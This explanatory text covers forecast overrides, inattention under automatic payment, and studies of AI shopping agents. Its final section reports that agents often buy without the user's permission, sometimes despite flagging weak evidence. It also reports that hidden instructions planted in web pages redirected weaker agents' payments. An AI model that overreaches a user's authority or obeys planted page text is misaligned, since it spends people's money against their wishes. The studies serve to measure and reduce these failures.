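Suppose the software's forecast is always 10 units off, too high half the time and too low the other half, and a merchant always changes it by 10. When she picks the right direction, the error disappears. When she picks the wrong one, the error doubles to 20 and the squared error rises from 100 to 400. She therefore has to be right more than three quarters of the time to reduce the average squared error. At the spare-parts chain, merchants' changes added a variance of 2,361, but their covariance with the software's errors was −2,065. The covariance counts twice, so the variance of the forecast errors fell by about 1,770, evidently because the merchants had useful knowledge.

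### Small changes and hopeful ones

If the merchant in that example changed the forecast by only one unit, she would need to be right 52.5% of the time. Small changes should therefore be easy to get right, even if they gain little, but in practice forecasters often get them wrong.

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Staff adjusted 75% of the software's forecasts on average, and 91% at the food company. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. At the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points.

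Most of the improvement came from large adjustments. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that forecasters need courage to make a large change, so they make one only when they have a good reason, such as reliable news of a coming event. Small changes often seemed meant to show that the forecaster was still doing the job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings adjusted fewer items as the meeting went on and they tired. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the journal article on the same data, reports that smaller adjustments often damaged accuracy, which suggests that many of them carried no information.

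The direction of the adjustment also mattered. Outside the retailer, more than a third of upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, as when a forecaster raises a forecast from 600 to 650 and the company sells 580. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. They calculate that if forecasters had been allowed only to lower forecasts, their adjustments would have cut the average error by over 20 points instead of 3.6.

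Accuracy is an imperfect test, though, because an empty shelf may cost a firm more than a full stockroom. The retailer's forecasters more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%, when they adjusted forecasts upward, but they were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. In terms of the formula, they were adding safety stock to μ. If the software also adds zσ√T, the shop pays for the same reserve twice. Kesavan and colleagues, who measured both accuracy and profit, also found that a more accurate forecast does not necessarily increase profit.

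### Reactions to software, and to penalties

Planners seem to react more strongly to a forecast's poor performance when they know that the forecast comes from AI. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, found this in two laboratory experiments and in about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer as it replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Planners generally lowered forecasts that ran too high and raised those that ran too low, and they made smaller changes as the software improved.

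If two systems have made the same errors, they need the same correction, so planners must be overreacting to the AI or underreacting to the older model. McKinley and colleagues think overreaction is more likely, because people expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it fails. Their findings cover the size of the adjustments, but not how much money the stronger reactions cost. At the retailer, the AI system was also the newer one, so planners may have made larger adjustments to its output partly because they were wary of anything unfamiliar.

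Other overrides come from the way a firm judges its managers. ReFED's *The Food Operating System* (2026), a report by an American non-profit that works on food waste, draws on more than 40 interviews, published research and pilot projects. According to The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*, it found that grocery managers frequently override accurate AI recommendations and order too much, because their performance scores fall far more for empty shelves than for spoiled food. Better software won't change this while the scores stay the same. In effect, these managers choose a higher z than head office did. In the washing-powder example, a manager who accepts running out in only 1% of periods needs a reserve of 28 boxes instead of 20. If the product were lettuce, some of the extra eight boxes would rot.

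Afresh, which sells ordering software for fresh food, says that stores follow 94% of its recommendations across more than 12,700 departments. It advises grocers to treat rising adherence as a sign that financial results will improve. But adherence would also rise if managers stopped checking the recommendations, or if they developed automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The figure also doesn't show whether the 6% of recommendations that stores didn't follow were the ones that needed changing.

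### Overrides in the warehouse

At Alibaba's warehouses, software tells workers which box to use for an order and how to pack it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. About three quarters of the switches were to a larger box, and packing took about 50% longer, according to Imdahl's slides on the study. Some of that extra time was probably due to awkward packages, which are slow to pack in any box.

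Sun and colleagues attribute some departures from the software's instructions to better information, such as when a worker can see a solution that the software missed. They attribute others to complexity, when the items would fit in theory but the worker can't or won't reproduce the exact arrangement. They trained a program to predict when workers would switch to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the new software or the old. Among the packages the program had flagged, the new software reduced switching from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time by 4.5%.

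Workers in both groups could still depart from the instructions, so the trial does not show what would happen if Alibaba made them obey. It does show that even when a worker's own solution is slow, an override can expose a fault in the software, such as an instruction to use an arrangement that saves cardboard but takes minutes to reproduce.

### Should a firm take the override away?

Automation alone earned less in the 2025 experiment, which is direct evidence that removing the person is not always efficient. Software can also make errors that almost any person would stop. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions algorithms that tracked competitors' prices and priced a textbook at $23 million.

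Human judgement is not always a safeguard. Merchants lost money by keeping old parts in stock, and the Alibaba buyers discussed earlier did worse than the algorithms. A manager who routinely adds a little to every order does not protect the shop from a wrong stock record, because she is not checking the record.

Field experiments probably understate how useful people are in a rare failure, such as an outage of the ordering system, because they average results over ordinary months and may not include one. They also test only merchants who are still practiced at ordering.

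Firms can restrict overrides without banning them. At the spare-parts chain, reviewing only new or high-margin products would have kept most of the gain. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, similarly finds that overrides help when past data are scarce or conditions uncertain, and can do harm when managers are under pressure from others or have the wrong incentives. John Aloysius, one of McKinley's co-authors, thinks planners should step in only when they know of a special event missing from the system's data, such as a supplier's strike.

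Designers can instead build some of the managers' judgement into the software, as van Donselaar and colleagues did. Columbia Business School says that Alibaba's newer stock system learned to avoid large orders when stock was already high, something experienced managers expect but earlier AI systems sometimes failed to learn.

Amazon appears to want managers to follow its algorithm's recommendations, at least on warehouse staffing. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, managers who bypassed a staffing algorithm complained that it recommended cuts after brief slowdowns in package volume. In a planning document, Amazon called enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism". The complaints don't show whether overrides improved staffing, and some of the managers may have been wrong. But if Amazon enforces every recommendation, it will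 have no overrides to compare with the algorithm's decisions.

Firms that allow overrides seldom learn from them. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. Without a record of the reasons and results, a firm cannot tell whether a manager raised an order because a shelf was empty or out of habit.

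## What happens to spending when paying takes no attention?

A household that pays its electricity bill by hand sees the amount every month. Automatic payment saves work and avoids late fees for forgotten bills, but it also lowers the salience of the price, which is how strongly the price draws the payer's attention at the moment of decision. People who don't notice what they are paying may use more, keep paying for things they no longer want, or miss a price rise.

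### A price that people half notice

A simple way to model inattention is to suppose that a payer behaves as if the price were θp, where p is the true price and θ is a number below 1. A fully attentive payer has a θ of 1. Let ε be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which consumption falls when the price rises by 1%. If ε is constant, the inattentive payer's consumption, as a multiple of the attentive payer's, is

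q(θp) / q(p) = θ^(−ε)

With an elasticity of 0.3 and a θ of 0.85, this comes to about 1.05, so a household that would have used $100 of electricity uses about $105 worth.

That does not make the household $5 worse off, because it gets electricity for its money. It leaves the heating on a little longer as long as the extra warmth is worth at least 85 cents for each dollar it really costs. The first extra unit is worth almost its full price and the last is worth 15% less, so on average the household overpays for the extra electricity by about half of 15%:

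direct loss ≈ ½ × 15% × 5% ≈ 0.4% of the bill

The household spends $5 more and loses about 40 cents. But the loss grows faster than the misperception. When θ is 0.5, consumption rises by 23% and the loss is around 6% of the bill.

This calculation assumes that the household can afford the extra $5 without borrowing, that the price stays the same, and that nobody else suffers, for example from the power station's smoke.

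### When the price setter responds

If payers react less to a price, whoever sets it has a reason to raise it. Economists have long suspected governments of doing this with taxes that people hardly notice. Milton Friedman helped introduce the system that deducts American income tax from wages, and later said publicly that he regretted it because he thought it had helped government grow. In *E-ZTax* (2009), Finkelstein tested the idea on American toll roads, where drivers had begun paying electronically instead of in cash.

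An electronic toll system deducts each toll from a prepaid account as the car passes. When the balance falls below a threshold, often $10, the system refills it from the driver's credit card or bank account. The card or bank statement shows the refill but not the individual tolls, as Finkelstein explained in an earlier version of the paper.

In May 2007 she surveyed 214 people who had driven along the Massachusetts Turnpike to an antiques show. When she asked what toll they had paid that day, 62% of electronic payers said they didn't know and guessed only when pressed, against 2% of cash payers. Including those guesses, 85% of electronic payers and 31% of cash payers gave a wrong figure. In a 2004 telephone survey of New Jersey residents who often crossed the Hudson by bridge or tunnel, 83% of the electronic payers who offered a figure got it wrong, against 40% of the cash payers.

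Finkelstein then collected toll histories, averaging 50 years each, for 123 roads, bridges and tunnels. Electronic collection began at 87 of them, at different dates between 1987 and 2005, so she could compare toll changes there with those at places that had not yet switched. After adoption, tolls rose about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than they otherwise would have, when the average rise was 2% a year. Drivers took up electronic payment gradually, and after about 14 years it made up about 60% of payments. By then tolls were 20 to 40% higher than they would have been with cash collection. Her estimates range from 17% to 38%, depending on how she accounted for electronic payment's discounts and gradual spread.

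She found two likely reasons. First, drivers responded less to tolls as electronic payment spread. With cash collection, a 10% toll increase reduced traffic by about 0.6%, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of electronic payments weakened that response by about a tenth. (She had suitable traffic data for only 33 of the 123 facilities.) Second, raising tolls seems to have become politically safer. With cash collection, toll increases were about 75% smaller in state election years than in other years. With electronic collection that difference disappeared, most clearly in years when voters were choosing only a legislature.

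Other explanations fit less well. Electronic collection is cheaper to run, which if anything reduces the toll an authority needs. Drivers' willingness to pay more because it saves them time also seems an unlikely reason, since the cost of a round trip hardly rose when 40 bridges and tunnels halved the number of stops by collecting tolls in one direction only. Tolls also showed no unusual trend in the years before a road went electronic. None of these explanations would account for the change in election years.

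One of her survey results does not fit the θp model. Electronic payers who got the Massachusetts toll wrong guessed $1.33 too high on average, when the average toll was only about $1.15. With a θ below 1 they would have guessed too low. Finkelstein's own model is more general. If τ is the actual toll, the driver believes it to be

δ₀ + δ₁τ

Inattention lowers δ₁, so drivers' beliefs about the toll barely change when the toll does, but a high δ₀ can still make them overestimate it. Drivers who believe the toll is $2.50 regardless of the actual amount will not react when it rises from $1 to $1.25, so the authority can raise it without losing traffic.

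A price rise like this matters far more to the payer than the extra consumption. A 20% rise costs someone who used to pay $100 about $20, or 50 times the loss in the electricity example. The extra money is a transfer to the toll authority, and drivers may get some of it back if the authority spends it on repairs, but Finkelstein lacked the data to find out where it went. The authorities also raised the cash toll, so drivers who still paid cash and knew what they were paying faced the increase too.

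Toll authorities are public bodies, and most drivers have few other routes, so these percentages don't apply to a supermarket or a streaming service. Automation also doesn't always make buyers less responsive to price. Alipay's delegated buying, described earlier, places an order only when the price falls to the user's target. A seller that charges more than the target loses the sale even if the user has forgotten the order, whereas a direct debit pays whatever the company bills.

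### Electricity and water

The best-known study of automatic payment and household consumption is Sexton's *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects* (2015), which uses billing records from 1994 to 2010 from Santee Cooper, a publicly owned electricity company in South Carolina. According to Duke Today's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment*, there were more than 14 million monthly household records, 13% of which involved automatic payment, and 3 million business records, 3.4% of which did. Sexton compared how electricity use changed when customers enrolled in automatic payment with how it changed among customers who did not enroll.

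Household electricity use rose by 4 to 6% with automatic payment, and the published abstract gives 4.0%. For businesses, TCAP, a group of Texas local governments that buys electricity, quotes an increase of 7.3% to 8.1%. In the θp model, where customers respond to a fraction θ of the price p, the household figures imply a θ between 0.82 and 0.88 if the elasticity is 0.3. Low-income customers used 6.7% more on "budget billing", which spreads the year's cost evenly over the months so that payments don't rise in the months of highest use.

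Duke Today reports that Santee Cooper customers on automatic payment spent about $1.6 million on extra electricity in 2010. If they acted as though the price were 85% of its true level (θ = 0.85), their direct loss was nearer $120,000, because the extra heating, cooling and light were worth most of that money to them.

Comparing each customer before and after they enrol in automatic payment controls for permanent differences between those who enrol and those who don't, such as house size, but not for changes that coincide with enrolment. For example, a couple with a new baby may enrol because they are short of time, and use more heating because someone is now at home all day.

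*The Effect of Financial and Social Incentives on Water Conservation* (Lott, 2017) examines automatic payment and water use in Reno, Nevada, from 2003 to 2017. Customers who enrolled in automatic payment tended to live in areas with older, richer and better-educated residents. Before they enrolled, their water use followed a similar trend to other customers' use. Afterwards it rose by 2 to 3%. The increase took three or four years to appear, which is consistent with habits drifting when customers don't check their bills. Customers who later left the scheme cut their use by nearly 2%.

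Lott also found increases at every level of property value, about 3% in the cheapest fifth of homes and 1.5% in the most expensive, and concluded that the cause was inattention rather than rising income. This test is weaker than it looks, because a home's value indicates how rich a household is, not whether it has become richer recently. The slow start also leaves several years in which something else could have changed.

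Other evidence confirms that bills affect behaviour, though the effect is smaller. *Dynamic Salience with Intermittent Billing* (Gilbert and Graff Zivin, 2013) used hourly smart-meter data from suburban San Diego and found that households cut their electricity use by 0.6 to 1% after a bill arrived. Their attention then faded until the next bill. If Sexton's 4% is right, regular bills probably also influence slower decisions, such as whether to replace an old fridge.

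The Reno figures show how much extra spending and harm can differ. An extra 2% of water costs the average automatic payer nearly 60 cents a month, but with an elasticity of 0.3 the direct loss is only about two cents. The water company takes 21 cents off each bill paid automatically, so the customer is better off overall. The city may not be, because when the company asked for voluntary savings during a drought, automatic payers used a further 6% more than other customers, perhaps because they had missed the appeals.

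### Forgotten subscriptions

A forgotten subscription may give the subscriber no benefit at all, unlike overused electricity. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) used card payments to ten large American services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers, to measure how long people keep paying. When a bank replaces an expired or missing card, the subscriber usually has to enter the new details and therefore decide whether to keep the service. Around the time of replacement, the services lost 8% of their original subscribers a month, compared with 2% in other months.

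Most customers had evidently not switched to a different card, because spending on groceries and petrol soon returned to its old level on the new cards. Some might still have moved the subscription to another card.

Einav and colleagues then estimated how long people would have stayed if they had made a fresh choice every month. In their model, a subscriber thinks about cancelling each month with probability λ, which averaged 0.18, or about once every five or six months. Someone who permanently loses interest in a service therefore pays for another (1 − λ)/λ months on average before cancelling, which is about 4.6 months, or $46 for a service that charges $10 a month.

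Inattention raised the services' revenue by 87% on average, with increases ranging from 14% to 230%. Subscribers to the service with the largest increase stayed for an average of 14.2 months, compared with 3.9 months if they had been attentive. The effect was larger among people the researchers expected to be less experienced with money. For the 1.4% of customers who had used their card to borrow cash, which is expensive, the ratio of actual revenue to revenue under full attention was 75% larger than for the others.

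The same data also fit a model in which people remember the subscription but find cancelling it a nuisance. Under that model, the estimated average gain in revenue is 120%. Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more but call their evidence for this circumstantial. If they are wrong, making it easier to cancel would help more than a reminder.

Both models treat the number of initial subscribers as fixed, so they probably overstate what sellers gain from forgetful customers. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain at a European newspaper, in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically. Some customers evidently expect to forget to cancel and don't sign up, so a company that relies on forgetfulness loses their business.

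### The automatic minimum on a credit card

A credit card holder who sets up automatic payment has to choose how much to pay, usually either the full balance or the minimum the lender will accept (Gies College of Business, 2024). For people who normally clear their balance, automatic full payment almost eliminates late fees and has little downside.

Automatic minimum payments can be expensive. In *Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments*, Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues (2022) attribute about 8% of all the interest cardholders ever pay to automating the minimum. In an earlier version, they put the figure at 12% and explained why. People who usually paid the minimum would occasionally pay a round sum, such as £100, £200 or £500, and it was these payments that reduced their debt. Once they no longer had to deal with the bill each month, they made such payments less often. At an interest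 rate of 20%, skipping one £200 payment costs about £40 over the next year. The extra interest came to two or three times the late fees they avoided.

But running short of money may lead someone both to switch to the automatic minimum and to stop making extra payments. Wang (2024), in *To Pay or Autopay?*, avoided this problem when studying whether people make the minimum payment at all. Wang compared otherwise similar customers on either side of a sudden change in a card company's practices, including how it prompted customers to enrol. A small prompt accounted for half of all enrolment. Automatic payment raised the chance that a customer made the minimum payment by 20 to 29 percentage points, more than double the rate without it.

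This is a large benefit, and memory is a poor substitute for automatic payment. Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues found that cardholders who set up automatic payments after a late fee protected themselves against forgetting again, while those who relied on memory remained as likely as before to pay late. The automatic minimum therefore helps cardholders when they would otherwise have paid nothing and harms them when they would have paid £200, and many cardholders are in both situations in different months. Persuading people not to use it may not reduce their debts. Benedict Guttman-Kenney, who helped to test nudges for this purpose, told Chicago Booth that they "don't work at changing economic outcomes".

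### When is it sensible not to look?

Some inattention is reasonable under the break-even rule for reviews. The household in the electricity example loses 40 cents a month by ignoring its bill, but reading the bill and adjusting the heating would take three minutes, worth 75 cents if the household values its time at $15 an hour.

A household should still check its spending occasionally, just as a firm should spot-check its invoices. If time is valued at $15 an hour, a three-minute look at the bank statement every three months costs $3 a year, and it would stop an unwanted $10 monthly subscription after three payments at most. But people need some idea of what they might find to judge how often to look, and many don't have one. In a 2021 survey by the consultancy West Monroe, cited by Einav and colleagues, nearly 90% of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. On average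 they spent more than three times their first guess.

Ignoring a price can be reasonable for each buyer and still leave all of them paying more if the seller responds by raising it. No single driver could have kept a toll down by watching it, so each had little reason to try, and tolls rose for everyone. Better information might not have been enough to prevent this. Some toll authorities sent every electronic payer a monthly statement, while others sent one only on request. Finkelstein detected no difference in how much the two groups raised tolls, but her estimates were too imprecise to rule out a fairly large one.

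## Does an AI agent buy what its user would have bought?

An AI agent works toward a goal instead of following a fixed instruction, so it can make two kinds of error. It can choose the wrong product, such as a perfumed washing powder for a household whose child gets rashes. It can also choose the right product but buy it when it should have asked first, for example by ordering a year's supply of the usual powder from a seller that doesn't accept returns. This second error is overreach, which means doing more than the user asked for or would have allowed without being consulted.

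An agent that knew its user's tastes perfectly would avoid the first error but could still make the second. Researchers have mostly tested for the two errors separately, in simulated shops.

### Picking one product out of eight

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where an agent views eight products in two rows of four and picks one. In tests with only one right answer, the best models of the time almost always obeyed an instruction to stay within a budget or to buy a certain colour or brand.

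The AI agents did worse when they had to notice the better product for themselves. When one of several otherwise identical listings was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o failed 25% of the time. When one listing had a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to pick it in 71.7% of trials, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always picked it. An agent picking at random would have failed in 87.5% of trials.

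These mistakes cost little. An agent that misses a 1% discount 63% of the time overpays by about 0.6% on average, and the failures were much rarer when the discount was 10%.

A larger experiment found influences that cost more. In each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 random versions of the page. They shuffled the positions, attached labels such as "Sponsored" at random, and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then fitted a model that gives each product j a score U and converts the scores into probabilities:

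P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

The sum runs over all eight products. Anything that adds b to a product's score multiplies its odds by e^b. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9 and turns a 10% chance of selection into 24%. The other effects on a product that starts with a 10% chance look like this:

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
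|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models were more likely to choose a product in the top row. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller that moved into that row could charge about 2.1 times as much and sell just as often, because the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score and the score falls by 1.623 times the natural logarithm of the price (e^(1.224/1.623) ≈ 2.1). With GPT-4.1 the seller could raise its price by nearly as much, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash by only 17%.

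A preference for the top row can make sense, because a real shop may list its best products first. But GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth, so they can't all have been following a sensible rule about where shops put good products.

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still affected their choices when they received a plain list of product data instead of a page. Telling them to put price first worked better. It made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick", though some of the position effect remained.

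The choice also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models picked it about 25% of the time. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row. A household could therefore receive a different product even if its request, the products on offer and their prices stayed the same.

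Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Most of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points.

### Are people any better?

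Unlike Allouah and colleagues, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) also tested human shoppers, though on a small scale, in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. They had agents choose between similar products in 50 pairs, and in some trials they added a persuasive line to one product's page, such as "This product is a best seller!" They ran more than 80,000 trials across 17 models and recruited 30 people online, who made 1,500 choices in total between the same pairs.

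The agents reacted far more strongly than people did. Averaged over all the influences tested, the effect was about 7 percentage points for people and between 13 and 31 for the models. For people, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 5 points, a lower price by 9.4 and a persuasive line by 9.9, and only the last effect was statistically significant. Fourteen of the 17 models favoured the higher-rated product by roughly 30 to 80 points, and 13 favoured the cheaper one by 15 to 34.

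Cherep and colleagues describe the agents as strongly biased, but some of the difference between agents and people is to be expected. A person who likes one of two lamps will choose it whatever its rating, so a group of 30 people with different tastes will look insensitive to ratings. An agent that knows nothing about its user has little except ratings and prices to base a choice on. The participants also didn't receive the lamps they chose, so they may have chosen carelessly.

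The effect of the order in which products are shown is harder to excuse. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it was shown first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely to. Order affects people's choices too, but in this experiment the effect was only 4 points, which could have been chance.

The agents responded just as extremely to their users' wishes. When Cherep and colleagues added the sentence "The user is on a tight budget," price dominated the choice and ratings mattered much less. A sentence about trusting experts made the agents follow an expert recommendation almost every time. Someone who mentions a tight budget usually means that price should count for more. An agent that chooses on price alone will buy the cheaper of two pairs of shoes, even if the user would have paid an extra pound for a pair that lasts twice as long.

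### When sellers have agents too

In the experiments above, the sellers' pages did not answer back. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation from Microsoft, put agents on both sides. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors among 300 businesses, asked the businesses' agents about prices and facilities, and paid for one of the offers. They measured what each customer gained as

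U = V × F − P

An agent's gain is V × F − P, where P is the price paid, V is the value of having the request met, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. V is set at twice the average price of the items. If the meal a customer wants costs $20 on average, V is $40. An agent that pays $18 for the meal gains $22 if the restaurant has the outdoor seating the customer asked for, and loses $18 if it doesn't.

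When the simulation gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more businesses. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning. Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see, even though an agent can in principle compare far more sellers than a person has time for.

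The agents also tended to accept the first offer that arrived. They chose it 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and hardly ever chose the third. This does no harm if all the offers are equally good, and a busy person might do the same, but an agent loses almost nothing by waiting. If most buyers behaved this way, a restaurant would gain more from answering a second sooner than from cooking better or charging less.

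Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses make false claims, using fake awards, invented reviews or warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. These claims had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and little on GPT-4.1, but GPT-4o and two small open models sent more money to the businesses that made them. Sellers or outsiders can also put hidden text in a web page, written to look like an instruction to the agent, and this often redirected all of the weaker models' payments.

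Anthropic has also tested agents in real trade. In Project Vend, its model Claude ran a small shop. In a later experiment, agents negotiated, bought and sold on behalf of real people, and PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* describes the outcome as useful and efficient but occasionally weird. An agent's shopping for a household is harder to judge than its running of a shop, because no figure like profit shows whether the household got the products it would have picked.

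### When should an agent stop and ask?

Pochampally and colleagues found that users often regret letting an agent act when it oversteps the authority they meant to give it, including when they rate its work a success (cited in Mittal, Neville and colleagues, *Babysitting AI Agents*, 2026).

In *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan studied where that limit lies for purchases. They work for the research arm of ZOZO, a Japanese online fashion retailer. Their example is a shopper who dislikes stiff, narrow shoes and whose agent finds a discounted trainer with a wide toe. The shoe suits her, but whether the agent should buy it unasked also depends on whether reviews confirm the wide fit, whether she can return it, how the price compares with what she usually pays, and whether the pressure to hurry is real.

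To separate these considerations, they began with a favourable case: the product suited the shopper's taste, the evidence on the point she cared about was good, she was free to return the product, the price was normal and plenty were in stock. They then changed one factor at a time, keeping the product and the request the same. In one version the reviews contradicted each other, in another the sale was final, and in another the price was close to the shopper's limit. A few versions combined two problems, such as a huge unexplained discount from a seller with no ratings. They took the shoppers' concerns from real reviews of clothes and hotels, and wrote the evidence, prices and return policies themselves.

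Fifteen people then took the role of the shopper. For each case they judged, they chose the most they would let the agent do: not buy, ask before buying, or buy automatically. They gave 1,110 answers across 270 cases.

Even in the wholly favourable case, respondents would not let the agent buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers. They rejected the purchase outright in four of those answers and wanted the agent to ask first in the other 33. This fits an Accenture survey of 25,590 people that Shimizu and colleagues cite, in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

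The answers also suggest a way to score an agent. Count "don't buy" as 0, "ask first" as 1 and "buy automatically" as 2, and let a be the agent's action and h the person's limit. Then

overreach = average of max(0, a − h)

overcaution = average of max(0, h − a)

In the favourable case, an agent that always bought would score 0.65 for overreach and 0 for overcaution, because it would go one step too far for 33 answers and two steps too far for four. An agent that always asked would score 0.06 for overreach and 0.41 for overcaution. Which is better depends on how annoying the questions are and how costly an unwanted purchase is, but an agent that always asks never buys without permission.

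### How often agents bought without permission

Shimizu and colleagues gave the same cases to 16 models. Among the cases in which a given person had withheld automatic purchase, the models bought anyway between 39% and 87% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so least, and Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B most. (These figures count putting an item in the cart as buying, but almost all the agents that got that far went on to the checkout.)

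This is partly because the agents were told in their prompt that the user wanted the purchase completed and did not want to hear from them unless truly necessary. When Shimizu and colleagues used a prompt that asked only for suggestions, the models stopped at recommending. The researchers therefore also tried five instructions to buy, ranging from "buy only if certain, else ask" to "just buy the best match". With the most cautious wording, the models held back in nearly every case where the evidence was missing or contradictory. With the most permissive, they held back in about 60% of such cases, though several Gemini models still refused almost always, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini almost never did.

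The models that bought least without permission also failed most often to buy when people would have let them. The people chose "ask first" in about half of their answers, but the models asked in only 4% of cases and mostly either bought or didn't buy without asking.

Some of the models' purchases are hard to defend. In 60% of the cases where a model bought despite missing or contradictory evidence, it had reported the problem, so it had read the page correctly but did not act on what it read. When the case stated that the product was a poor match for the shopper's taste, the models still bought it 89% of the time, although 71% of the human answers did not authorize an automatic purchase. A low-stock warning made people more careful when the evidence was weak, but it made the models more likely to buy. With permissive instructions, most models also stopped treating a final sale as a reason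 to hold back.

The models' handling of price was more mixed. When the price was 20% above the shopper's stated limit, they bought only 0.4% of the time. Below the limit, under neutral or permissive instructions, they bought at least 91% of the time regardless of the price. With a £50 limit, an agent would buy as readily at £45 as at £6, but almost never at £60. This supports the use of spending caps, but a cap set high for convenience does nothing to discourage the agent from paying a price just below it. That may not be an error, because someone who names a limit may well mean that any price up to it is fine. The people in the study disagreed with each other more about price than about almost anything else.

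### How far to trust these figures

Participants pretended to be a shopper and judged invented purchases, and nobody spent any money. They came from the researchers' professional and academic circles. Two were researchers on the project, though both answered before seeing any results. With those two excluded, participants still did not allow automatic purchase in 25 of 45 answers in the favourable case.

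Agreement was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shimizu and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement reflects real differences between people, because each person's answers helped predict their other answers. They didn't ask anyone to judge the same case twice, so they can't say how much of the remaining disagreement was indecision.

The cases were also short summaries with a labelled line for each factor. The researchers repeated some tests on five of the models using long, cluttered product pages. The gap in purchase rates between good and weak evidence shrank only from 65 to 57 percentage points, so the short format does not seem to have caused the main result.

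### A second model that checks the evidence

Shimizu and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, a cheaper model checks before each purchase whether the product information settles the user's main concern. If it doesn't, the system prompts the user instead of buying.

This check stopped every purchase with weak evidence, for all 16 models and all five instructions, and interrupted only 2% of purchases with good evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, it asked for confirmation 181 times, compared with 657 under a rule of always asking. Fewer requests are better because people may approve carelessly if an agent asks too often. The independent second model was worth using, because relying on the buying agent's own report of the evidence would have stopped only 60% of the purchases with weak evidence.

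The researchers had deliberately made the evidence either clear or inadequate, which made it easier for the checking model to tell which it was. Real product pages are often vaguer. The check also covers only the evidence, so it would approve a well-reviewed pair of shoes even if they were non-returnable and in a colour the shopper hates.

### A rule for each person

The second remedy is based on the finding that people differ on when they would allow automatic purchase. Shimizu and colleagues fitted a simple statistical rule to each person's answers to predict when that person would allow it. After 30 to 40 answers, the rule correctly predicted a median of 79% of the person's remaining answers (range 61 to 93%). Rules based on other people's answers were much less accurate.

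The personal rules were also more accurate than the best of 80 combinations of model and instruction, chosen separately for each person. Accuracy was 81 to 86% against 74% for clothes, and about 80% against 64% for hotels. Changing the instruction makes an agent more or less cautious in general, but it does not tell the agent that one user worries about returns and another about price.

People allowed automatic purchase of clothes in only about 25% of cases, so a rule that never bought automatically would have been right about 75% of the time. This makes the result for clothes less impressive than it looks. The personal rules improved on such a rule much more for hotels, where people allowed automatic purchase in half of the cases.

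Rules for one kind of purchase may not work for another. One of the researchers judged all 270 cases. When a rule based on that person's answers about clothes was applied to hotels, or the reverse, it was right only 31 or 32% of the time, no better than guessing among three options. If this is typical, a household would have to answer a few dozen questions about groceries, then more about clothes and travel. At 15 seconds a question, 40 questions take ten minutes, which is reasonable for groceries that an agent will buy every week for years, but not for one hotel booking.

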